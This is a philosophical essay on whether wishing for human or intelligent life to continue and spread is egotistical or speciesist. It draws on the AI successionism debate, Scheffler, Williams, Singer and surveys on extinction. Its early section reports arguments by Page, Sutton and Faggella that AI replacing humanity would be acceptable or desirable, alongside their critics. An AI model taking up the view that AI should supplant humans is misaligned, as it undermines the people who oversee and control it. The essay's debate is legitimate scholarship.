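# Is it egotistical to want intelligent life to spread through the universe? Human continuity and the value of other forms of life

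## What the wish is, and what it could mean to call it egotistical

Human continuity means the survival of humanity, either as a biological species or as a lineage that includes changed or artificial descendants. Many people want this, and some also want humans, or an intelligence descended from them, to settle other planets and eventually other star systems, bringing minds to a universe that looks mostly lifeless. Critics of this larger wish call it selfish, prejudiced in favour of our own kind, or self-important on a cosmic scale, and in everyday speech "egotistical" can mean any of these. Whether they are right depends on exactly what a person wants and what the critic objects to, both of which most people leave vague.

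### The dispute at present

The question used to have little practical importance, because nothing was likely to replace humanity. Work on artificial intelligence has made it more important, and some of the sharpest debate now comes from people who build or fund AI.

The best-known quarrel of this kind took place in 2015 at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, where Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page argued about the dangers of AI. Page called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to the digital life-forms of the future. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) takes this account from The New York Times. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. In Isaacson's telling, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude," and called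 human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should put out. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, asked whether, if AI did kill everyone, it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that biological extinction was not the point, since the light of human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He later told The Wall Street Journal that he thought "it would be OK" for humans to go if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Yoshua Bengio,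 one of the most cited scientists alive, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime.

In September 2025 people sympathetic to Sutton's side of the argument met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were also there. Faggella argued, roughly, that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity now carries it as a torch carries a flame but may not be the best torch. If an AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral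 value that no human can imagine, then humans should let it. The alternative, he said, was to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to stay a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella congratulated him on his courage in coming.

People who side with Carson do not usually think they are defending a prejudice. Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), imagines a fleet of conscious, highly advanced aliens coming to kill everybody and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win, and he doubts that "specieist" is the right word for this, any more than "racist" would be for a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out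 his people. In October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he sees as the industry's unspoken assumption that human primacy in the world will end. OpenAI published the text as *The Silent Consensus*, though the views are his own. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball argued that humanity's history of building society and civilisation justifies its continued control of events. He himself calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

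Musk no longer fits neatly on the side he was on at the party. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens its story with a 2014 tweet in which he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) On 5 October 2026 he wrote that sending superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (Mother Jones, 2026) took him to mean that humanity fulfils its purpose by building the thing that tramples it. By December he was saying on a podcast that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, as Gândul reported in *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have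 wanted several different things all along, perhaps without noticing.

The investor Peter Thiel had the same difficulty in June 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. In the exchange, which Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* reproduces, Thiel hesitated and said "There's so many questions implicit in this" before answering yes. He was right, at least, that the question contains many others.

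### Five wishes

Someone who says that humanity, or intelligence, or life ought to go on could want any of the following:

1. *Homo sapiens* survives (the species wish).
2. A human lineage survives in some form, however changed (the lineage wish).
3. Some intelligence survives and spreads, wherever it came from (the intelligence wish).
4. Life of any kind spreads, whether or not it thinks (the life wish).
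5. There are many good lives, whoever lives them (the good-lives wish).

Suppose the Earth will become uninhabitable in ten years and there is time to build only one ship. It could carry a few thousand ordinary people, or scans of human minds that will rewrite themselves until no ordinary person would recognise them. It could carry a machine intelligence, designed from scratch, that may or may not feel anything. It could also carry capsules of hardy bacteria, or the equipment to rescue a distant planet of contented grazing animals from a disaster of their own. Five members of the launch committee could each vote for a different cargo and be indifferent to the other four, without any member being confused. The member who votes for the bacteria might accept the people as her second choice, but only because they carry microbes in their guts.

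Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about human extinction, says that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* questions the word "us". Bodies that need oxygen, water and food would struggle even on Mars, and they could not reach other galaxies. So anyone who hopes to see "us" in other galaxies is probably hoping for much-altered descendants, which is different from hoping that *Homo sapiens* survives.

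Outsiders tend to lump together people who hold the lineage wish and people who hold the intelligence wish. Émile Torres, a critic of both groups, distinguishes them in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Some people want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Others want to build AIs from scratch and let them take over. Torres also separates the hope that such beings will exist from the hope that they will replace humanity, but doubts that the two would stay separate for long, because posthumans would have no use for us and some use for our resources. A successor, in the strict sense, is any being, biological or artificial, that takes humanity's place. A person can therefore want changed descendants, or intelligent machines in space, without wanting a successor.

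There is no sharp line between wanting our lineage to continue and wanting only intelligence to continue. A researcher from one of the large AI companies told Samuel over drinks after the symposium that he did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Whether he still holds the lineage wish depends on whether we count such AIs as our descendants.

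Other people value life but don't need it to be intelligent. *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism* describes a movement, half serious and half a work of art, whose members would stop having children and let humanity gently fade away for the Earth's sake. They want life to continue without us, at least on this planet. Patheos' *Is it the end of us?* traces the disagreement to beliefs about meaning. Anti-humanists believe the universe is meaningful whether or not humans are conscious of it. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present human limits, believe it would be meaningless without minds, though those minds need not be human.

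The intelligence wish differs from the good-lives wish because intelligence could spread without feeling anything. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and welfare is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. Alexander describes an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI is clever and it spreads, so it literally fulfils the intelligence wish, but nothing in it is conscious, it makes no art, and it does science only to make paperclips faster. He would accept an AI successor much more readily if it were conscious, consisted of distinct individuals, cared about things like art and philosophy, and did not take over by force. Most people who say they want intelligence to spread probably have similar conditions in mind, which brings their wish much closer to the good-lives wish.

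A further distinction applies to all five. A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. One person may want *Homo sapiens* to survive because she thinks humanity has final value. Another may want this only because he expects humans to bring about many good lives, and he will have to give up the wish if he comes to believe that some other being would do that better. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for giving it up on roughly those grounds.

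### Three charges

Egoism is giving weight only, or too much weight, to one's own interests. It concerns a person's reasons, so someone who holds any of the five wishes could be accused of it, and the content of the wish won't settle whether the accusation is right. For example, a donor could pay to put bacteria on a distant moon so that the moon would bear her name. The charge applies most naturally when the person expects to be there to enjoy the result. Torres writes of people who hope to upload their own minds and literally own galaxies. They have an obvious stake in the lineage wish. A biologist at the symposium perhaps had one too. He thought that only a select group of humans would make it through a merger with AI, and Samuel suspected that the group would look much like the guests. The good-lives wish is the hardest to call egoistic, since it gives the wisher's own life no more weight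 than any other. A critic would have to show that the reason people give for it is not their real one.

Speciesism is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. To call a preference speciesist is to assume that beings outside our species have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and to assume impartiality, the requirement to give equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the argument famous, holds that speciesism is a prejudice of the same sort as racism. The charge applies directly to the species wish when a person prefers *Homo sapiens* to some other being because of its species. It applies less well to the lineage wish. An uploaded mind that has rewritten itself many times hardly belongs to a biological species, so a person who prefers it to an equally happy alien is favouring her own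 descendants, much as people favour their grandchildren. Philosophers call this partiality, and it needs a separate argument.

The other three wishes do not mention a species, so this charge does not apply to them, though a critic could make similar ones. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and writes that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". By that standard, someone who would rather see living things spread than machines is favouring one material over another.

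Part of the force of the speciesism charge comes from history. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, concedes in the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) that humanists used to deny feelings, intelligence and moral standing to other living things. Having corrected that mistake, she says, people easily go further and decide that the future need not include humans either, and they then accuse anyone who objects of a "parochial attachment". She thinks this further step is a symptom of something wrong in society. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, describes a much harsher accusation. He told The Wall Street Journal that some in the tech industry feel that people who favour humans over AI have caught "a reprehensible mind virus", as Landymore quotes him.

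Egotism is an inflated view of one's own importance, and here the critic is objecting to a belief. The philosopher Vincent Lê, whom Science and Culture quotes in *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), explains one strand of accelerationism as a critique of "human narcissism", and asks why we keep believing that the universe revolves around us. Sutton made a milder version of the point on a panel about AI and human goals. He spoke there of the arrogance of presuming that human objectives are the best ones, in the paraphrase of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

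People who hold the species wish or the lineage wish often believe that humanity is the most important thing there is, but they need not. Musk told Page that he liked humanity, which is not a claim about its importance. People who would happily see humanity disappear can also have a very high opinion of its role. Landymore accuses enthusiasts for replacement of egotism because they treat humans as an expendable stepping-stone to superior minds, and so give humans an indispensable part in the history of the cosmos. A critic could say something similar to a person who thinks that life will reach other worlds only if humans take it there, or that the universe will hold few good lives unless humans see to it. But these claims about the universe, however grand they sound, could be true, and someone who believes them on good evidence is not an egotist for doing so.

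## Whether the wish is self-interested

Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that a wish is not selfish merely because it is one's own. People sometimes conclude that it is. Suppose a woman leaves her savings to a programme for deflecting asteroids. She wants to do it and thinking about it pleases her, so on this view she is only pleasing herself. Butler agreed that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own affection as self-love is, and that the pleasure of satisfying it is one's own. But if that made it self-love, he argued, no creature could ever act from any other motive, and we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who runs into certain ruin for a friend.

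Butler uses "self-love" to mean a general desire for one's own happiness. Our other affections aim at particular things outside us, and we could get no happiness from those things unless we already wanted them. Eating gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. In the same way, the woman is pleased that people will be safe from asteroids because she already wanted them to be safe, so her pleasure can't explain why she wanted that. But wanting something other than her own happiness doesn't make her a good person. Butler thought hatred was as distant from self-love as love is, since people also ruin themselves to destroy an enemy.

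Bernard Williams's essay "Egoism and Altruism", in *Problems of the Self*, offers a way to check whether a wish is about the person who has it. Williams rewrites every want as "I want that *p*", where *p* describes whatever would satisfy the want. If *p* has to mention me, the want is an I-desire, and otherwise it is a non-I desire. But an egoist can have non-I desires too. He may want Smith to pay some money into the bank, but only because he wants the money himself, and this desire would vanish if he got the money some other way. So Williams also asks what a desire depends on, and calls a non-I desire "basically" non-I if it depends on no I-desire. An I-desire can also depend on a non-I desire. I may want to help Mary only because I want her to have help, and then I will be just as content if someone else helps her first.

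The wish that there should be people a million years from now does not mention the wisher. It can hardly depend on a desire to get, enjoy or witness anything, because the wisher will be dead by then. People who expect to upload their minds and be there in person are an exception. For everyone else, the wish might still be about oneself in two ways.

The wish might be self-interested if the wisher only wants the comfort of believing that humanity will go on. Williams tests this by imagining a manipulator who offers you a choice. In the first option, humanity survives, but you spend the rest of your life believing that it won't. In the second, humanity dies out soon after you, but you die believing that it flourished. Someone who only wanted comfort would choose the happy delusion, while someone who wanted humanity to survive would choose the misery, perhaps after some hesitation.

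Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to win posthumous fame. His desire was plainly about himself, even though he would not live to enjoy the result. Williams sets such cases aside as peculiar because the man figures in the outcome only as someone other people mention, but they are the most important cases for wishes about the distant future.

### Scheffler's two catastrophes

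Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that the survival of other people after our deaths matters to us far more than we notice. He does not believe in life after death, and uses "the afterlife" to mean this survival of others. He asks each reader to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

Scheffler thinks few of us would respond to humanity's coming end by saying "So what?" or by working out whether the end of all torture and misery made up for the end of all love and joy. He expects that most of us would feel dismay and that many of our activities would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher would have particular reason to be discouraged, because a cure may be a long way off and would be valuable for the many people it helped over a long time. The same goes for much political activism and for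 building things that are meant to last, and people would probably be less keen to have children. Private comforts and pleasures would be affected least, though Scheffler isn't sure what would still be comforting.

Yet people do cancer research now, knowing that they may well die before anyone finds a cure, but the work would lose its point if everyone else were going to die before then too. Scheffler infers that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own. By "us" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is.

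The asteroid kills everyone we love, which may be the real source of the dismay. Scheffler's other case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes this complication. Human beings have become infertile. Everyone now alive can live out a normal life, but nobody will be born, so the only people missing from this future are people none of us has met. Even so, in a passage quoted in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), James's characters lose interest in food, sex, art and nature, and their world fills with "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". The handout concludes that "We're not as egoistic as we think". Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* states Scheffler's conclusion more strongly, as the claim that we care more about unborn strangers than about our personal survival. Scheffler calls this the limits of our egoism, a label that Bioethics Today's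 *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes as controversial.

The asteroid case shows that we care about things other than our own experiences. As Scheffler says, the thought of the asteroid would not distress us unless the asteroid itself mattered to us. But this does not rule out egoism, because Herostratus also cared about something other than his own experiences. A desire can concern what happens after the wisher's death and still be egoistic.

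The infertility case is better evidence, but it has weaknesses. James invented the lassitude, and real people might behave differently. They would also have selfish reasons to despair, since the last generation would grow old with no young people to grow their food or nurse them. And the case doesn't show that strangers matter *more* to us than we do. In James's world everyone now alive will die and no one will replace them, so the despair may be a response to the two facts together. To compare them, we would have to ask whether people would still despair if the present population lived on indefinitely without successors. Scheffler would probably expect them to, since he argues in *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures, that immortality would undermine our values as well. But that is a further claim, and many people who would like to live forever will not accept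 it.

### Successors as a means to our own meaning

A critic can accept everything Scheffler says about our reactions and still argue that the wish for future people is self-interested. If our projects would feel pointless without future people, perhaps we want future people so that our projects won't feel pointless. Some of Scheffler's readers come close to using his argument this way. Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, presents it as a source of "self-regarding" reasons to protect future generations, and hopes that these reasons will move people in rich countries who have ignored moral appeals about the climate.

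Scheffler answers by contrasting humanity's survival with a mineral in your diet. Suppose that a deficiency of the mineral would make you lose all confidence in your work. You would need the mineral for anything to matter to you, but you wouldn't say that it mattered more to you than your life. Humanity's survival is different, he says, because we also care about it in its own right. Its end would also strike us as a *reason* why other things mattered less, whereas the deficiency would only cause us to care less about them.

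Butler's point about pleasure strengthens this reply. The cancer researcher finds meaning in her work because she wants people not to die of cancer. If she did not care about future patients, their absence could not take that meaning away. We can test this by imagining a pill that would restore all her enthusiasm in a world with no future patients. If she wanted successors only to keep up her own sense of purpose, the pill would be as good as having them. I suspect most researchers would find the offer slightly insulting. A novelist who writes in order to have readers in two hundred years might be more tempted, and the critic may well be right that his wish is self-interested.

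Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* also includes replies that approach this question differently, among them Susan Wolf's "The Significance of Doomsday", Harry Frankfurt's "How the Afterlife Matters", and Seana Shiffrin's "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?"

Wolf doubts that so much would have to lose its value. People who knew they were the last generation would still have reason to care for and comfort one another, and she thinks this could make music, gardens and good company worthwhile again. Frankfurt also plays down the loss. A reader's blog notes on the book (2014) summarise what appears to be his reply, that we care about future people who will share our values, or at least appreciate what we did for them, and that there may be an evolutionary reason for this. He adds that Scheffler's case rests on guesses about how people would react, which data could overturn.

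These replies weaken Scheffler's claim that we depend on future people, but they also weaken the critic's. If the last generation could lead perfectly meaningful lives, nobody needs successors to have a meaningful life. A person who saw this and still grieved that humanity was ending would not be grieving over her own lost sense of purpose.

Frankfurt's hope of being appreciated leaves some room for self-interest. Shiffrin asks whether we want later people to preserve the particular things we value, such as our language or our kind of music, or want there to be people who value things for good reasons, even if they discard everything of ours. The second wish leaves less room for self-interest because it gives one's own tastes no special place. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks we have reason to care about humanity's fate because we are attached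 to humanity, rather than because our lives get their meaning from contributing to its future. On his account, a retired person with no projects left could care about extinction as much as a busy scientist does, which seems right.

Anyone who does want successors purely as a source of meaning faces a further problem. Each generation would need the next one to "pay in", to use a phrase from the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and this would have to continue forever. But Scheffler accepts that humanity will end eventually. Its last members would then get nothing back, and someone who cared about them for their own sake would have to count that as a drawback.

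### What people say about extinction

Frankfurt's complaint that the matter needs data is fair, and some data now exist. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then asked a harder question, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it ends humanity's future should choose the second step. Schubert and his colleagues describe people who choose it as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

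They put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, each of whom saw one of five versions. One was the plain version above, and another replaced people with zebras, because zebras could die out without much effect on humans. In a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, which is close to Scheffler's infertility case. A fourth added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way", even if 80% died first and humanity had to recover. The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran two of the versions, the plain one and the one with the very good future, with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regard reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among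 those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think that people who see the plain version focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. Thinking about zebras or sterility makes the immediate suffering less vivid, so more people notice that something has ended. (In the American sample the effect of sterility narrowly missed statistical significance.)

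But an egoist would also give the majority's answer to the plain version. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people gives me a four-in-five chance of dying, and killing the rest adds only the remaining fifth. The plain version therefore can't separate sympathy from self-interest, but the version with the very good future can to some extent. The participant's own risk of dying is the same in both versions, and a participant who survived the 80% catastrophe would probably be dead long before humanity had recovered. An egoist would have no reason to change his answer, yet the British share more than tripled. Most of these people were presumably responding to the good lives that others would lead. Some may have been responding to the added detail that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which isn't a selfish concern either.

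In both countries, more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras than when it was humans. This is hard to explain if people want humanity to continue out of self-importance.

All of these replications come from the same team. The newest survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), has an author from that team. It adds Chinese participants but does not repeat the three-way comparison. About 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten in either country said it would be good. The reasons that the Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. People are comfortable giving these reasons to a researcher,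 and they may have others that they didn't report. Most people seem to want humanity to survive, but when 251 other Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### Wanting a legacy

Scheffler himself describes motives that are partly about the self. He says that people want to be remembered, and that many feel being "gone" means being forgotten. If friends and relatives outlive us, the future seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party we had to leave early. A nation or a tradition can give the same comfort for longer, because we can imagine feeling at home among its later members even though they won't know our names.

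Psychologists call such feelings symbolic immortality, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for a sense of living on through one's children, work, faith or the natural world. In *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found that people usually gave less to future beneficiaries than to present ones, but that this reversed when they were first prompted to think about death. In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked some participants to write about the legacy they hoped to leave, and those participants then gave more to an environmental charity than the others did. Experiments that remind people of death have a mixed record, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the classic results. Still, the hope of a legacy probably makes many people more generous to the future than they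 would otherwise be, though they may have other motives too.

Suppose, however, that somebody funds a refuge that will save humanity from a pandemic only because he wants a statue in it. We may think less of him, but the refuge still saves people, and if their survival is good, he was right to want it, although for a poor reason. Evolutionary explanations don't discredit the wish either. Natural selection may well have made us care about our descendants, but Scheffler points out that an evolutionary account of parental love would not show that it isn't really love.

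A selfish motive should still make us more careful. Someone who expects to own a galaxy has a reason to persuade himself that colonising galaxies is good for everyone, so we should check his arguments more closely. His motive will also influence which future he picks. If he used space in a refuge for a statue of himself when it could have held another fifty people, that would be evidence that he cared more about his own legacy than about their survival.

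### Three substitutions

Readers can test their own wish by changing one feature of the future at a time and seeing whether they still want it. Scheffler admits that guesses about how we would react to imaginary situations are unreliable, and the survey answers above varied greatly with the wording, so it helps to imagine each case in some detail.

One test is to imagine that people are flourishing ten thousand years from now, but no record survives of you, your country, your language or anything you worked on. If you would no longer care whether these people exist, you want something like the lasting fame Herostratus sought by burning the temple of Artemis. If you would care somewhat less, you probably have mixed motives, as most people do.

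*They are not your descendants.* Your family line died out early, and the people of the future all descend from strangers. Scheffler avoids resting his argument on children because he thinks childless people also want a personal connection with the future. But a parent who would lose the wish in this case is not an egoist. She wants her grandchildren's grandchildren to live well for their own sake, and Williams would say that her concern is too narrow, which is a different fault. The same applies to someone who cares only about the future of his own community. Westerink discusses this possibility as a challenge to Scheffler, who writes as though our concern extends to humanity in general.

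*They are not human.* This test comes in degrees. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, which began as scans of human beings and still have much the same psychology. Many people would not think of this as extinction. In a further case, these minds change until we would find them completely alien. Mogensen thinks that people who want to conserve what now exists will naturally stop counting them as human. People who care mainly about whether good values govern the future might accept any amount of change, provided it happened for the right reasons. In the most extreme case, the beings have no connection with the Earth at all.

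Many wishes that pass the other two tests will fail somewhere along this series. Such a failure may be evidence that a person prefers her own kind, but it isn't evidence of egoism, because she can want *Homo sapiens* to survive without any thought of herself, just as she can want a cathedral to survive. Williams, whose earlier work helped define egoism, defended such a preference in his essay "The Human Prejudice".

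## Whether it is a prejudice in favour of our own species

A man who leaves his fortune to white strangers because they are white is prejudiced, though not selfish. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* in particular to survive could be prejudiced in a similar way. This charge usually comes from Peter Singer's claim that favouring humans is the same kind of wrong as favouring a race, and Williams wrote "The Human Prejudice" largely to answer it.

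### Singer's argument

Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, reconstructs Singer's case from his books *Animal Liberation* and *Practical Ethics*. It has two stages, which join up like this:

1. All humans are equal.
2. If all humans are equal, they are equal in the sense that we should give equal consideration to equal interests.
3. So we should give equal consideration to equal interests.
4. If we should do that, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.
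5. So we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.

Two interests are equal when satisfying them would do their owners the same amount of good. Jaquet imagines Hugh, a human who listens to Chopin, and Pete, a pig who wallows in mud. If the music does Hugh exactly as much good as the mud does Pete, anyone who gives the music more weight because Hugh is human is a speciesist.

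The comparison with racism comes in at step 2. People differ in every capacity, and Singer doesn't want the case against racism or sexism to depend on there being no average differences between races or sexes. He therefore treats human equality as a rule about how much people's interests count, rather than as a description of what people are like. But there is no obvious reason to apply such a rule only to humans. A speciesist discounts an interest because of its owner's species, much as a racist does because of its owner's race.

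Singer can still favour humans in many ways. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. For example, a pig doesn't need the right to vote, because it has no interest in voting. He also thinks killing a being is more serious if it is aware of itself as existing over time, as most humans are and many animals aren't. So he could consistently save a ship full of people before a planet of grazing animals. But he rules out preferring people to equally self-aware aliens with equally good lives just because the people are human.

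Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, says he found Singer's charge compelling for a long time before he began to doubt it. Singer's principle is about "like interests", and Kagan asks what makes two interests alike. Jaquet sets out this objection as a dilemma. If interests have to be alike in every way that matters morally, nobody would disagree with the principle, but a speciesist would say that the species of whoever has the interest is one of the things that matter. If they only have to be alike in how much good they do, the principle does forbid speciesism, but it also conflicts with other things people believe. Suppose two prisoners are equally miserable, and one is innocent while the other is being justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's misery should count for more. Many also think parents should give extra weight to their own children.

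Singer answered that he does mean interests that do equal good, and that someone who weighs them equally can still punish the guilty, because punishment deters other criminals. As Jaquet says, this misses the point, because the intuition is that deserved suffering matters less even when it deters nobody. Jaquet also finds a gap at step 2. A rule of equal consideration for equal *human* interests would explain human equality just as well, so a speciesist can accept that rule and condemn racism without contradiction.

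Jaquet nevertheless agrees with Singer that speciesism is wrong, but for a different reason. He argues that we should not discount anyone's interests because of a merely biological difference, meaning one that entails nothing about their mind, such as eye colour. He borrows an example from the philosopher James Rachels, who took it from a science-fiction story about a teacher from Mars. The teacher thinks and feels exactly as a human does, but his pupils on Earth abuse him because his body is different, which is clearly wrong. Jaquet thinks being human is also a merely biological property, because some humans have such severe cognitive impairments that knowing someone is human does not tell you what kind of mind they have.

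This argument is harder to resist than Singer's, and it applies directly to humanity's possible successors. If they had minds like ours and differed only in what they were made of, someone who preferred us for our bodies would reason much as the pupils do. But the argument depends on "human" being a merely biological word, which Williams's defenders deny.

### Important to whom?

Williams's *The Human Prejudice* begins with older ideas about our place in the universe. Renaissance admirers of humanity thought that we were splendid and Luther thought that we were wretched sinners, but they all assumed that our condition mattered to the scheme of things. Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about how tiny the Earth is, seemed to think that we had some cosmic importance, but very little. Williams replies that failing a test of cosmic significance is different from there being no such test. If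 the universe has no point of view, humans can neither matter nor fail to matter to it, but they still matter to us. Someone can put humans first without believing that they are more important in any absolute sense. She may believe only that they are more important *to us*, which Williams thinks is "hardly surprising".

This is a good answer to the charge of egotism, but a racist could also say that white people are more important to him. Williams replies that few racists have stopped at that claim. Once they had to justify themselves to outsiders, or to the people they mistreated, they came up with false claims about intelligence and character. People who favour humans don't usually feel they need such claims. If we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without asking how clever they are.

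Williams's opponents want a better reason than "it's a human being", and usually suggest self-awareness or rationality. He asks why those should be better reasons, since we value human beings as well as those qualities. If his opponents say that it is simply better for the universe to contain rational minds, regardless of who cares about them, then in his view they have returned to believing that the universe itself favours some things over others, and they think it favours qualities most of us have. Insects have also evolved in spectacular ways, but nobody supposes that the universe favours them.

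But *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice”*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, objects that people who deny that humans come first do not need a cosmic point of view either. Someone who thinks that suffering is equally bad in any species is a human being making a human judgement, just as Williams is. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, made a similar point in a 2010 reply to Williams. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against both Savulescu and Singer, but concedes that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality rather than humanity as such, except that this person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's. If that is the only argument, neither a person who prefers humans nor one who would be just as pleased with happy aliens is making a mistake about the universe.

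Williams also attacks a device that many utilitarians use, an imaginary observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet to make it stop. Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would take on everyone's happiness as well, and Singer adds that only an extreme pessimist would then expect the observer to want the planet gone. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. He compares the case to Ivan's question in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whether you would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one small child. Anyone who agrees with Grau should be uneasy about human continuity too, since any long human future will surely include some tortured children. Williams himself concludes instead that we shouldn't take such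 an observer as our guide, because we can't care equally about all suffering and stay sane.

### The well-meaning aliens

Williams ends with a story in which benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking aliens arrive on Earth. They are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the aliens *on principle*, not just because we couldn't beat them.

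Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters would use a slogan like "Defend humanity". This would be an ethical appeal, much like those a small nation makes when a larger one tries to absorb it. He concludes that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use all the time. We rarely spell it out because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal on behalf of its own kind. He admits that people can argue about whether such loyalties are good, and that lies and violence often accompany them. Still, he says in the essay's last line, which Grau quotes, that he finds plenty to loathe in human beings, but not their sense of themselves as a species.

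Singer answers that we should resist our "tribal instincts" and join whichever side is doing what is right. He thinks it fanciful to suppose that a fair and far-sighted judge would ever find it necessary to remove our species, but he would accept it if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that people attacked by superior beings could defend themselves out of self-interest, even if morality were on the attackers' side. But he thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial *morality* could justify resistance.

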